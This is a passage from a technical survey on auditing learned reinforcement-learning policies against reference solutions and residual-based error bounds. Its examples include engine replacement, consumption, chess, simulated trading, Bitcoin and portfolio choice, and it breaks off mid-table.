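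This second calculation assumes that the learned policy (the incumbent) resumes after one changed action, which is called *incumbent continuation*. Both calculations are correct, but the reference's action values apply to a garage that will decide optimally from next month on, while the second calculation's values apply to a garage that will keep using the faulty policy.

| What the garage does | Total cost from mileage 4 |
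|---|---|
| Follows the faulty policy | 58.00 |
| Replaces now, then follows the faulty policy | 60.00 |
| Never replaces | 49.00 |
| Follows the reference | 31.13 |

The table includes never replacing because that policy results from choosing the action that looks better in each state under incumbent continuation. Every replacement leads to mileage 1, where the faulty policy wastes money, so keeping looks better in all six states. An auditor who switched to never replacing would improve on the faulty policy but still be far from the optimum.

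Following the reference saves 26.87, even though one of its changes raises the cost when made alone. We can see why from the version of the loss identity that combines the old policy's action values with the new policy's visits. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) also uses this version. Starting at mileage 4, the reference makes 2.91 discounted visits to mileage 4, each of which loses 2, and 2.62 discounted visits to mileage 1, where keeping the engine gains 12.49 each time. The unrounded figures give a net saving of 26.87.

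Kakade and Langford's guarantee that a complete switch of policy helps applies only if the new policy chooses a better action in every state, judged by the old policy's values. The switch to the reference fails this condition at mileage 4 and still cuts the cost by almost half. The effect of single changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect of replacing a policy. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) also proves that making single changes one after another can take exponentially many steps to reach a policy that no further single change improves.

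### Later mistakes in consumption and in chess

People who expect to make mistakes later face the same problem. Lian (2023), in *Mistakes in Future Consumption, High MPCs Now*, analyses a consumer who lives for three periods, with no interest and no impatience. If this consumer receives $300, the optimal plan is to spend $100 in each period. But if the consumer will spend only a quarter of the remaining money in the second period, instead of half, Lian's formula gives about $115 as the best amount to spend in the first, because saving is worth less when the savings will be badly divided. An auditor who uses the optimal plan as the reference would count the extra $15 as overspending.

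Philosophers disagree about whether such predictable failures affect what somebody ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the disagreement with a professor who could review a student's paper but would not do it after agreeing to.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured the effect in chess. Each team had a strong player and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them would make it. The weak player on both teams was Maia, a program that imitates human amateurs. One team's strong player was Leela, a superhuman engine. The other team's was a program that looked two moves ahead and allowed for the possibility that Maia would make them. This program's team scored 66.5 per cent against Leela's, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess, the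 same program scored only 14 per cent against Leela.

The program's moves in the team games were slightly worse than Leela's by a strong engine's evaluation, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability compared with 1.16. But the program's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Some of this difference arose because the program also steered the opposing Maia into difficult positions. An audit that used the engine's evaluations as action values would have wrongly ranked Leela above the program for this game.

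### Information that the learned policy does not have

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to show what happens when the reference has more information than the player. In the version with four doors, door 1 gives a reward of 1 to a player who enters a fixed code, which can be learned. Of the other three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good door is chosen at random each round. An expert who can see the good door gets 2 per round. A player who cannot see it does best by opening door 1 for a reward of 1.

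If the expert is the reference, the auditor would find that this player disagrees with the expert in every round and earns 1 less than the expert each time, although nobody with the same information could do better. Training the player to copy the expert would worsen its results, because it would learn to pick one of the three other doors at random, which loses 0.67 per round on average.

The auditor can correct for this by *information matching*, which averages the reference's action values over the states that the learned policy cannot distinguish. Opening door 2 is worth 2 one time in three and −2 otherwise, or −0.67 on average. Door 1 is worth 1 wherever the good door is, so it now has the highest value and the disagreement disappears.

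The averages are still calculated as if later decisions will use the expert's information. Suppose the player could also wait one round for a fee of 0.1. For the expert, waiting is worth 1.9, because the expert will open the good door next time. That holds wherever the good door is, so the average is also 1.9, and waiting looks better than door 1. A player who chose by these averages would wait forever. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) criticises QMDP, a 1995 planning method that chooses actions by such averages, for the same reason. QMDP treats the hidden state as visible from the next step on, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

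Sometimes no single set of values can support the best policy for an agent with limited information. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) gives an example in which two states look the same to the agent, and the best policy enters this pair from one place but avoids it from another. The pair's value would have to be above zero to justify entering and below zero to justify avoiding it. Matched values can therefore remove an unfair comparison, but they do not always identify the best policy available to the network.

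How much the missing information matters depends partly on how randomly the hidden state changes. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots to imitate experts that could see the full state. In their theoretical model, imitation competes well with ordinary reinforcement learning when the hidden state changes predictably, but random changes can leave an error that more training cannot remove. In their experiments, imitation became less competitive as they added motor noise.

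In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) study language models that learn from a teacher with access to the student's complete answer. They prove that, in a problem they construct, the teacher always succeeds but a student that imitates it perfectly does not change. When the answer has ten steps, the student succeeds one time in 512. Their condition for useful teaching uses incumbent continuation, which values each possible next step by the chance of success if the unchanged student completes the answer.

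### A market with trading costs

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, address both problems in an audit of networks that trade in a simulated market. A hidden signal z partly predicts the next return r:

z′ = 0.9 z + random shock

r = β z + random noise

In each period, the network chooses a position h of −1 (betting on a fall), 0 or 1 (betting on a rise). Its reward is

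h · r − c · |h − h_previous|

where c is the cost of changing the position by one unit. With the main settings, a signal one standard deviation above its average predicts a return of 1, and c is about 1.2. The discount factor is 0.99. The trading cost creates a no-trade band, so a network that rarely trades may be behaving well. (*Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) solves a similar problem exactly.)

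The networks receive the signal only with added noise. At the highest of three noise levels, the noise varies as much as the signal. Zeng and colleagues used PPO to train 50 networks at each level, with a different random seed for every network. These networks receive the current noisy observation and their own position, but no earlier observations.

Like the networks, the reference has no access to the hidden signal, but it uses all past observations. It combines them using a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the newest observation and a forecast based on earlier ones. At the highest noise level, the settings imply a weight of about 30 per cent on the newest observation and 70 per cent on the forecast. The networks do not receive this forecast. Value iteration then finds the best policy on a grid of forecasts, observations and positions. Using a finer grid did not change which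 policies were flagged at the highest noise level.

### The four stages of the audit

Q\* denotes the reference's action values, and Q^b denotes the action values of the learned policy b under incumbent continuation.

1. Compare the policy with the reference in the states that the policy visits. The advantage of trading in state s is Δ\*(s) = Q\*(s, a\*) − Q\*(s, no trade), where a\* is the reference action. The policy misses this advantage if it leaves its position alone with a probability above 0.9. Flag the policy if it misses more than 10 per cent of the total advantage, weighted by its visits.
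2. Match the information. Let y be what the network sees, its current observation and position. Compute Q̄(y, a) = E[ Q\*(s, a) | y ], averaging over the policy's visits to states that look the same, and flag policies again using these values.
3. Test single trades under incumbent continuation. Compute Q̄^b(y, a) = E[ Q^b(s, a) | y ] in the same way. For each observation where the policy misses an advantage in stage 2, check whether Q̄^b(y, recommended trade) − Q̄^b(y, no trade) is negative. If so, the advantage has reversed.
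4. Replace the policy. Build a rule that always takes the action with the highest Q̄(y, a), run it at every step, and compute J(new rule) − J(b), where J is the average reward per period.

The table shows the results at the highest noise level.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| With the reference's full information | 49 of 50 policies flagged |
| With matched information | 38 of 50 policies flagged |
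| Single trade, then the policy resumes | 99.3% of the missed advantage reverses in the 38 flagged policies |
| Matched rule at every step | All 50 policies improve, by 0.245 per period on average |

Zeng and colleagues also split the average action gap into two parts:

E[ V\*(s) − max over a of Q̄(y, a) ] + E[ max over a of Q̄(y, a) − Σ over a of b(a|y) · Q̄(y, a) ]

Here V\* is the reference's value function and b(a|y) is the probability that the policy chooses a. The left part (0.099) is the loss from not being able to tell states apart, and the right part (0.193) is the loss from choosing badly given what the network sees. Missing information therefore accounts for about a third of the total gap of 0.293.

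### Why a bad trade can belong to a better policy

Nearly all of the recommended trades are harmful if the network resumes, yet a rule that makes them at every step improves every network. Both can be true because of trading costs. Suppose the expected return is 1 in the coming period and shrinks by 10 per cent each period after that, and opening a position costs 1.2. If the trader holds the position, the expected discounted return is about 9.2, so the trade is worthwhile. If the network closes it after one period, the trade earns 1, while opening and closing the position cost about 2.4.

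The single-trade test and the replacement test also cover different decisions. The single-trade test covers only observations where the network misses an advantage, weighted by how often the old network visits them. The new rule can change the action in every state, including how long it holds a position, and it visits different states. As in the engine problem, gains elsewhere can outweigh changes that look harmful under the old policy's values.

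The identity also implies that a rule can beat the old network only if some of its actions improve on the old network's under incumbent continuation. Zeng and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the best action according to Q̄^b. It also improved all 50 policies, but by only 0.024 per period, about a tenth of the matched rule's gain. The engine problem showed the same pattern when incumbent continuation led to never replacing the engine.

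The matched rule was not guaranteed to succeed, because its values assume that later decisions will use the full history. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the reference's values with the same weights for every policy, instead of weighting them by each policy's own visits. That rule gained 0.200 on average but improved only 39 of the 50 policies, so an auditor who recommends a replacement has to run it.

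### Networks with better information

Zeng and colleagues also trained networks that take the last eight observations as input, and others that take the Kalman filter's estimate. The table compares them at the highest noise level.

| What the network sees | Policies flagged | Average missed advantage | Average action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 49 of 50 | 0.243 | 0.293 |
| Last eight observations | 38 of 50 | 0.252 | 0.291 |
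| Kalman estimate | 23 of 50 | 0.127 | 0.163 |

Eight observations reduced the number of flagged policies but not the average missed advantage. A policy is flagged when it crosses the 10 per cent line, so the number flagged can fall while the average stays the same.

The Kalman estimate contains everything the reference uses to predict returns, so missing information cannot explain why 23 policies in the last row were flagged. Networks given this estimate earned 0.133 more per period than networks that saw only the current observation. The matched rule, which also saw only the current observation, earned 0.245 more than those same networks. At this noise level, PPO's poor use of the current observation seems to have reduced earnings more than the missing history did.

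In a separate experiment, the networks saw the signal without noise. The audit flagged 11 of the 50 networks on the states they visited. Their average action gap was 0.356 per period, against 0.030 for the other 39. Zeng and colleagues flagged the same 11 when they varied the 0.9 and 10 per cent cut-offs. When they instead gave the three positions equal weight, raising the 10 per cent cut-off to 20 per cent reduced the number flagged from 11 to 1, so the result depended on which states they counted.

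Continuing with the incumbent policy reversed 91.9 per cent of the missed advantage even in these fully informed networks, so the reversals do not depend on missing information.

### Checks with planted faults

To check that the audit can tell different faults apart, Zeng and colleagues built three faulty rules, without training any network:

- A rule that ignores past observations but otherwise makes the best choice by the matched values. The audit attributed its whole gap of 0.180 to missing information.
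- A rule that has full information but refuses to trade wherever the reference would. The audit attributed its whole gap of 0.492 to bad choices.
- A rule that takes the reference action now and the worst possible action in every later period. This reversed 97.8 per cent of the advantage of trading.

The first two results follow almost directly from the definitions, so they are useful mainly as a check on the program. For instance, a rule that always picks the action with the highest matched value cannot have a gap measured against those values. These results also involve one fault at a time, while a trained network may have several, and they do not show why training produced a fault.

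Given the third result, the 99.3 per cent reversal rate is weak evidence that the network was right not to trade. Very bad later decisions can make almost any good trade look harmful, so the high rate may only mean that the network's later decisions are poor. The gains from replacing all 50 policies favour this second reading.

### A replay on Bitcoin prices

Zeng and colleagues also tried replacing decisions in a real market. They trained 50 PPO networks on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023, with a cost of 1.5 basis points per unit of position change. Nobody knows the optimal policy for this market, so they could not use a reference or match information. They could only change the policy and measure its reward on past prices.

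The change was a simple rule they wrote by hand. When a network was more than 90 per cent likely to keep its position unchanged, and buying orders strongly outweighed selling orders or the reverse, the rule took a position in the direction of the imbalance. It held that position for 60 minutes before the network could act again. They chose the holding time and the size of imbalance needed to trigger the rule from nine combinations, using 2024 data, and then tested the rule unchanged on 2025 data.

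In 2025, the rule improved 46 of the 50 networks, and the average gain was 135 basis points a day. Trading costs fell by 138.7 basis points, and returns before costs fell by 3.7. At 1.5 basis points per unit, the saving equals about 92 fewer units of trading a day. The networks had been trading far too much, and forcing them to hold positions for an hour may account for most of the gain. The test does not separate that effect from that of the order-imbalance signal.

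A network that loses heavily to trading costs can improve by 135 basis points a day and still lose money. Zeng and colleagues note that never trading earns zero, and that their results do not establish a profit or an advantage over holding Bitcoin.

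## Residuals and error bounds that need no reference solution

Most of the comparisons so far need a reference solution. When a problem is too large to solve exactly, researchers can still check whether a network's output satisfies conditions that every optimal solution satisfies. These checks require only the model and the network. Small, solved problems remain useful because researchers can compute both the check and the true error on them, and see whether a good result on the check means a small error.

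### Four checks

The *Bellman residual* is the amount by which an estimated value function V fails to satisfy the Bellman equation in a state:

r(s) = V(s) − min over a of { c(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ] }

If the residual is zero in every state, V is the optimal value function, because the equation has only one solution. Another common version of the residual uses a fixed policy's action instead of minimizing over actions. A residual of zero in every state then means only that V is correct for that policy. In the engine problem, the value function for never replacing the engine has a residual of zero in this second version, although the policy costs 50 from mileage 5 and the optimal cost there is 31.13.

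The *one-step improvement gap* of a policy in a given state is the most it could gain by changing its action there once and then resuming (the assumption of incumbent continuation). If the garage that never replaces engines replaces one at mileage 5 and then returns to its policy, its total cost falls from 50 to 42.86, so the gap there is 7.14. The gap equals the Bellman residual (in the version with the minimum) of the policy's true value function. An auditor can estimate it by simulation, without knowing the optimum.

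In a discounted problem like this one, a policy with no gap in any state is optimal, but a gap of zero in a single state does not show that the policy's action there is optimal. The faulty policy that replaces the engine at mileage 1 and keeps it at mileage 4 has no gap at mileage 4, although the reference solution replaces the engine there.

The *Euler error* checks a consumption or investment rule. The auditor takes next period's consumption from the rule, uses the Euler equation to work out what consumption should be today, and expresses the difference as a percentage of the rule's consumption today. In the Brock-Mirman model with a capital share of 0.36 and a discount factor of 0.96, the optimal policy invests 34.56 per cent of output. A network that invests 36 per cent consumes 2.2 per cent too little, and its Euler error is 4.2 per cent. The lecture notes *Projection Methods for Dynamic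 Models* treat the Euler error as a measure of how irrational a decision-maker is. They call an error of 1 (100 per cent) unacceptable and put the limit for real people at around 0.00001.

When next period's shocks are random, the Euler equation holds only on average over them. As Scheidegger points out, the residual for a single shock can differ from zero even if the policy satisfies the equation. Peng and Guo therefore simulate several futures from each test state and average over them before assessing the error.

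*Accuracy of Numerical Solutions Using the Euler Equation Residuals* (Santos, 1998) shows that the error in a policy is of the same order of magnitude as its Euler residuals, with a multiplier that depends mainly on the discount factor and the curvature of the payoff. This relationship fails near a switching boundary. Two periods before the end of the retirement problem, a worker with wealth of 31 should consume 17.3 and retire next period. Consuming 24.1 and working next period also satisfies the Euler equation exactly, so the Euler error is zero even though consumption is 6.8 too high.

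*Shape restrictions* are properties that theory guarantees for the optimal solution. In the engine problem, the optimal policy must be a cut-off, because replacing costs the same at every mileage while the cost of keeping rises with mileage. Of the four policies that contain one mistake each, two violate this restriction. One replaces at mileage 1 but keeps at 2, and the other replaces at 4 but keeps at 5. The check finds the mistake at mileage 5 even though that mistake costs nothing when the garage starts with a new engine. The other two policies pass because they are cut-offs, although in the wrong place. A shape-preserving network passes by construction, so passing doesn't show that it is accurate.

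Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička tested the Euler error on a simple model that a dense grid can solve very accurately. Over 4,096 simulated states, their network's errors averaged less than 0.005 per cent, and its policy closely matched the grid's. Results like this make Euler errors more credible in models that no grid can solve. For one such model, with 113 dimensions, Scheidegger cites average errors of about 0.01 per cent. Tests on simple models are weaker evidence for models with abrupt decisions.

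### From the largest residual to the error in value

Let ε be the size of the largest Bellman residual over all states, and D the largest difference between V and the optimal value function V\*. Write TV for the result of applying one sweep of value iteration to V. In every state,

V − V\* = (V − TV) + (TV − V\*)

The term V − TV is the residual, so its size is at most ε. A sweep leaves V\* unchanged and multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the size of TV − V\* is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

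D ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

The largest value error is at most 10 times the largest residual when γ is 0.9, 100 times when γ is 0.99, and 10,000 times when γ is 0.9999, the monthly discount factor that Rust used.

Rearranging the same terms shows that D is at least ε/(1 + γ), so a large residual means that the values are wrong somewhere by more than half the residual. A solution fails if even a lower bound on its error is unacceptably large, but a small lower bound does not show that the solution is good. *Lower Bounds on Approximation Errors to Numerical Solutions of Dynamic Economic Models* (Judd, Maliar and Maliar, 2017) develops a method for constructing such bounds.

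Errors in V matter for decisions only if they change which action looks best. Singh and Yee, building on a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas, bound how much the *greedy policy*, which takes the best-looking action under V, can lose relative to the optimal policy. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* write the bound as 2γD/(1 − γ), where D is the largest error in V, and say that it is probably loose. Rawat computes it for an engine problem with two mileage levels, stated in payoffs, with γ = 0.9. The estimated values are wrong by up to 4.01, so the bound is 72.1, but the greedy policy loses only 2.31. The bound is of no practical use here because the optimal policy is worth only 5.34 from low mileage.

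An auditor who knows the largest residual, ε, can bound the greedy policy's loss more tightly. The greedy policy takes the minimising action under V, so V has the same residuals in that policy's Bellman equation as in the optimality equation. V is therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of both V\* and the greedy policy's true values, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 20ε, whereas applying the two earlier bounds one after the other gives 180ε.

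All of these bounds apply the worst residual to every state. Reiter (2000), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Numerical Solutions to Dynamic Optimization Problems*, instead bounds the value loss from a given starting state using the Euler residuals along simulated paths, so states that the policy never reaches do not inflate the bound.

### A harmless residual and a harmful one

Suppose an estimate for the engine problem is 5 too high in every state. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation discounts these values, so it rises by 4.5 and the residual is 0.5 everywhere. The value error of 5 equals the bound. But the greedy policy is still optimal, because the estimated costs of keeping and replacing the engine are both 4.5 too high.

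Suppose the estimate is exact except at mileage 4, where it is 0.15 too high. At mileage 3, keeping the engine leads to mileage 4, so keeping looks 0.135 more expensive than it is. Keeping is actually better than replacing by only 0.11, so the greedy policy wrongly replaces the engine.

| Change to the exact values | Largest residual | Largest value error | Wrong decisions | Extra cost from a new engine |
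|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 in every state | 0.50 | 5.00 | none | 0 |
| Add 0.15 at mileage 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | replaces at mileage 3 | 0.31 |

Ranking the two estimates by residual or by value error would favor the one that leads to a wrong decision. Decisions depend on differences between the values of states, so an error that is the same in every state does not change them. The *span* of the residuals, the largest minus the smallest, is also unaffected by such an error. It is zero for the estimate that is 5 too high and 0.26 for the other.

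### Almost no residual and a large error

The bound on value error requires the largest residual over all states. In practice researchers often average the residual over a sample, and then it can be close to zero while the values are badly wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give two reasons. Write Δ for the error in an estimated action value. For a fixed policy, the residual is

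Δ(s, a) − γ · E[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. If the errors in successive states are similar, they largely cancel. The other reason is missing data. If the next state and action never appear in the sample as a starting point, nothing restricts the estimate there, and it can take whatever value makes the observed residual vanish.

Rawat constructs an example of the second problem in the two-level engine model. The evaluated policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, but the data contain no replacements at high mileage. Rawat sets the estimate for this missing state-action pair 10 too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three pairs.

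| Mileage | Action | In the data? | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low | replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High | keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High | replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The residual is zero, up to rounding, for every pair in the data. Keeping at high mileage leads to the missing pair one period later, so its estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9 too high.

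These estimates still rank the actions correctly in both states. If the missing estimate were 10 too low instead, all the errors would change sign and the residuals would still be zero. At high mileage, the estimated value would then be −5.69 for replacing the engine and −4.92 for keeping it, so the greedy policy would never replace it. Starting from high mileage, that policy is worth 2.00, less than half the optimal 4.31.

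Rawat also tested neural networks on a version of the Brock-Mirman model with 50 capital levels and two productivity levels. The data were 2,000 steps simulated under the optimal policy. Because that policy keeps capital near one level, the data covered only 11 of the 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. One training method minimised the squared residual directly, changing both sides of the Bellman equation at once. The other held the right-hand side fixed with a frozen copy of the network, as DQN does. Rawat trained ten networks with each method for 50,000 steps and compared them with the exact solution.

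| Average over ten networks | Minimise the residual | Frozen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual on the data | 0.00014 | 0.209 |
| Mean absolute value error, all feasible pairs | 7.38 | 7.31 |
| States where the greedy action is optimal | 7.2% | 6.0% |

The squared residual was about 1,500 times smaller for the networks trained to minimise it, but the two methods' value errors were statistically indistinguishable, and both methods produced useless policies.

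The data were extremely narrow, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, only that it can. An auditor with a simulator can avoid part of the problem by computing residuals for states and actions that the training data did not cover. Successive errors can still cancel, so the multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is necessary even when the auditor checks every state.

### How errors accumulate backwards

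In a problem with a last period, backward induction passes errors from later dates to earlier ones. Della Vecchia and Filipović (2026), in *Error Propagation in Dynamic Programming*, separate the sources of error and apply the analysis to American options. The holder can exercise an American option on any date up to expiry, so its value on each date is the larger of the payoff from exercising now and the expected discounted value of waiting.

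Their algorithm starts from the known payoff at expiry. On each earlier date it draws a sample of asset prices, simulates what might follow each of them, and averages the estimated values on the next date to get the value of waiting. It then fits a smooth function to the larger of that average and the exercise payoff. Three kinds of error arise:

- *Regression error*: the fitted function does not match its targets exactly.
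- *Sampling error*: an average over a limited number of simulated prices replaces the true expectation.
- *Propagation error*: the next date's value function, which the algorithm uses to compute the targets, is already wrong.

If e(t) is the root-mean-square error on date t and γ is the discount factor between dates, then

e(t) ≤ regression error + sampling error + γ · e(t + 1)

The regression and sampling errors together make up the Bellman residual on date t, so the earlier argument applies one date at a time. Discounting dampens the errors, as Della Vecchia and Filipović emphasise, but only slightly over short intervals. If each date adds an error of at most 1 cent and γ is 0.995, the bound after nine dates is 8.8 cents, compared with 9 cents without discounting.

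Option holders do not affect asset prices, which helps limit how errors grow. In other problems, an action may lead to states that the training sample rarely contains, so the multiplier on the next date's error can exceed 1 and errors can grow as the calculation moves backwards. Separating sampling error from approximation error helps in deciding what to fix. For example, simulating more prices reduces the sampling error but cannot correct a function that is too smooth to fit the kink where exercising becomes worthwhile.

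Della Vecchia and Filipović tested the algorithm on an option whose payoff depends on the geometric average of several asset prices, because an accurate benchmark exists for it. With 40 assets, they estimated a price of 2.55, against a benchmark of 2.56. There is no such benchmark for an option on the most expensive of 40 assets. They estimated 50.44, and two other approximate methods gave 49.53 and 50.70, but without a benchmark we can't tell which method is wrong. Even an accurate price doesn't guarantee that the exercise boundary is in the right place, because exercising and waiting have almost the same value near it.

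### A bound on the gain from changing one action

*Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) bounds the one-step improvement gap for an investor who wants high expected final wealth but dislikes its variance. With this objective, a plan that looks best at the start may not look best later. The target is therefore an *equilibrium*, a policy that the investor cannot improve on any date by changing only that date's action.

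The bound relies on several assumptions. The market moves between a finite number of regimes that the investor can observe, and trading does not affect the market. The policy depends on the date and the regime but not on wealth. Once the next regime is known, later shocks are independent of today's return. Returns have finite variance, and no combination of the risky assets is free of risk.

A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much the policy will earn from each regime onward. Today's return may be correlated with the next regime, so a good position today also hedges against changes in later earnings, and the critic's estimates determine how large that hedge should be. Theorem 1 states that the square root of the largest possible gain from changing one action is at most the sum of two terms. The *actor term* measures how far the chosen action is from the best one according to the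 critic. The *critic term* is proportional to S on the next date, a limit on how much the critic's error can differ between regimes:

S(t) = span of the critic's residuals on date t + ρ · S(t + 1)

As in the engine example, an error that is the same in every regime does not matter. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly today's regime affects tomorrow's. In a market with two regimes that each persist with probability 0.8, ρ is 0.6, so the effect of later errors shrinks by 40 per cent with each step back in time, even without discounting.

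Both terms are necessary. Tavakoli and colleagues constructed a policy that maximized its critic's value estimates, so the actor term was zero, but those estimates were wrong. Changing one action could gain 0.103, and the bound was 0.897. A researcher who monitored only whether the policy had stopped changing would have concluded that training had succeeded.

They then tested the bound on 20 policies in a 12-period market, which was small enough that they could compute the true gain. The table gives the averages in units of the investor's objective.

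| Quantity | Average over 20 policies |
|---|---|
| True largest gain from changing one action | 0.0009 |
| Bound with an exact model | 0.0013 |
| Bound from samples, using their variance | 0.0049 |
| Bound from samples, using only their range | 0.0361 |

Every bound exceeded the true gain for all 20 policies. The sample-based bounds used 786,432 new observations per policy. They also require a single risky asset, known limits on its return and independent draws, so they do not apply to an ordinary price history. Tavakoli and colleagues developed the version that uses the variance after seeing how loose the simpler one was.

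A loose bound can cause good policies to fail an audit. One policy had a true gain of 0.0005 but a sampled bound of 0.0050, so an investor willing to tolerate a gain of up to 0.001 could not have approved it, even though it met the requirement. The bound can also improve when the policy hardly does. In a separate comparison of training methods, removing the part of the critic's output that was common to all regimes lowered the average bound by 27 per cent but brought the policy only 0.6 per cent closer to the equilibrium.

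The theorem does not bound the gain from changing several actions together. For an ordinary discounted objective, the value loss is at most the largest one-step improvement gap divided by 1 − γ, but that inference is not valid for this objective. Even a perfect equilibrium may give the investor a worse result, judged from the start, than committing to a fixed plan. The theorem also does not cover trading costs or regimes that the investor cannot observe.

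### Certifying which constraints bind

Huh derives a different kind of certificate for the investor who trades on 30 dates and cannot hold a negative amount of the risky asset. Simulating the policy gives a lower bound on the optimal payoff. For an upper bound, Huh constructs an artificial market without this constraint and adjusts its returns so that the investor can do at least as well there as in the real market. A network computes the adjustments, and an algebraic step then makes them valid, so errors in the network only loosen the bound. The policy's value loss is at most R, the difference between the two bounds.

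Huh then converts R into an upper bound on the distance between the policy and the optimal one. If the payoff falls at least quadratically as the action moves away from the best one, the distance is at most proportional to the square root of R, so making the bound ten times smaller requires an R a hundred times smaller. Across ten trained networks, the bound averaged 0.050 and the actual distance from the dynamic programming solution averaged 0.017. The bound held for all ten. The least accurate network was 0.060 from the optimum and had a bound of 0.098, so requiring a bound of at most 0.05 would have correctly excluded it.

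A limit on distance cannot show whether a holding of exactly zero is optimal or only an effect of the network's output rule. Huh tests this by allowing a small negative holding on one date and then letting the policy resume. If this earns more than the upper bound for the original problem, the ban on negative holdings is binding, so the optimal holding in that state is exactly zero. The test certified 64 of the 290 states in which the dynamic programming solution held none of the risky asset, and none of the 670 others. With two assets and three constraints, it certified 111 of 374 cases, again with no false certifications.

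A state that fails the test remains undecided. Failures should be most common near the switching boundary, where a negative holding would gain so little that even a small R makes the gain undetectable. The test certified more zero holdings when the policies were more accurate, with 31 per cent certified for the five networks with the smallest R and 13 per cent for the other five.

The distance limit is an average over the states that the policy visits, so it gives no guarantee for any single state or for states the policy rarely reaches. It is also close to the true distance only when the upper bound is good. In markets with constant expected returns, where Huh could compute the adjustments directly, the limit was at most 2.3 per cent above the true distance with up to 50 assets. When a network had to learn adjustments that varied with a signal, the limit was about 28 times the true distance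 with 20 assets and about 45 times with 50.

The quadratic assumption excludes decisions that jump. The investor with the flat $8 fee has two equally good actions at the edge of the no-trade band, so even a value loss of zero does not determine the action. Huh, Kim and Jeong (2026) face a related limit in *Self-Consistent Adjoint Policy Iteration for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice*. They use the distance between a policy and its one-step improvement to bound the error in their own approximation of that improvement. They claim this bound only where the same constraints bind along every subsequent path, and not for paths that cross a switching boundary.

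## Where the errors lie in solved economic models

A continuous network blurs jumps in the optimal policy, and a network that scores discrete options can put the boundary between them in the wrong place. Networks also make errors for other reasons, several of which affect the same states, so we can't conclude from these two problems alone that most of a learned policy's errors lie in the discontinuous decision region.

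### Five explanations for the same errors

Four factors other than the switching boundary could explain the errors. A network may be inaccurate in states that rarely came up in training, because few samples corrected it there. It may also be inaccurate near a constraint such as a borrowing limit. Many networks compute the share of cash to spend with a logistic function, which approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so a household that should spend everything always saves a little. Errors may also cluster around a regime change, such as retirement at a fixed age, if the network treats age as a smooth input. Finally, errors may persist in decisions that barely affect the training objective.

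Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and each suggests an experiment.

| Explanation | Where errors should appear | What should move or remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Switching boundary | In a band around the boundary, wherever it runs | Changing the problem so that the boundary moves |
| Rare visits | Wherever training had few samples, including far from any boundary | Starting training from a wide range of states |
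| Constraint | Next to the limit, even in problems without discrete choices | An output rule that can reach the limit exactly |
| Regime change | Just before and after the date, at all levels of wealth | Separate networks for the two regimes |
| Low weight | Increasingly where the weight is small, such as in old age | Rescaling the objective |

A map of errors alone can mislead, because the explanations overlap. The decision to retire, for example, comes late in life, when payoffs carry little weight, and people with unusual combinations of wages and pensions are rare. Suppose a network is wrong in 2 per cent of the states that training visited often and in 30 per cent of those it visited rarely, and that distance from the boundary has no effect. If most states near the boundary are also rarely visited, the counts might look like this:

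| | Often visited | Rarely visited | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 2 of 100 wrong | 90 of 300 wrong | 23% wrong |
| Far from the boundary | 10 of 500 wrong | 30 of 100 wrong | 7% wrong |

Errors are more than three times as common near the boundary, but only because training visited those states less. An auditor has to compare states with similar numbers of training visits, and preferably at the same age, to isolate the effect of the boundary.

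With discrete actions, the claim about disagreement is also partly true by definition. If each action is optimal in one connected region and a network chooses correctly in most states, its remaining mistakes will mostly look like a displaced boundary. The claim is therefore more interesting for value loss, but less likely to hold, because slightly misplacing a boundary usually reduces value only a little.

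### A portfolio problem with a fixed retirement date

In *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice*, Viard, Michaelides and Parpas trained four kinds of network on a life-cycle problem with 46 periods of work and 35 of retirement. In each period a household chooses how much of its cash to consume and what share of its savings to hold in a risky asset. Income is random until retirement, when a fixed pension replaces it. Dividing every amount by the household's permanent income leaves only age and cash as state variables, so dynamic programming on a grid gives an accurate reference solution. None of the networks had access to this solution during training.

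The four designs differ mainly in how they handle time:

- **One network** covers every age. Its inputs are age, cash and an indicator for retirement, and it trains on complete simulated lives.
- **Two networks** cover work and retirement. The retirement network trains first, starting from a wide range of cash levels. The program then freezes it and trains the working-life network.
- **One network per date** makes 80 networks in all. The program trains them backwards from the end of life, each on a wide range of cash levels, with all later networks frozen.
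- **One network per date with a shape penalty** adds a penalty when consumption falls as cash rises, or rises by more than the extra cash.

| Measure | One network | Two networks | One per date | One per date, shape penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
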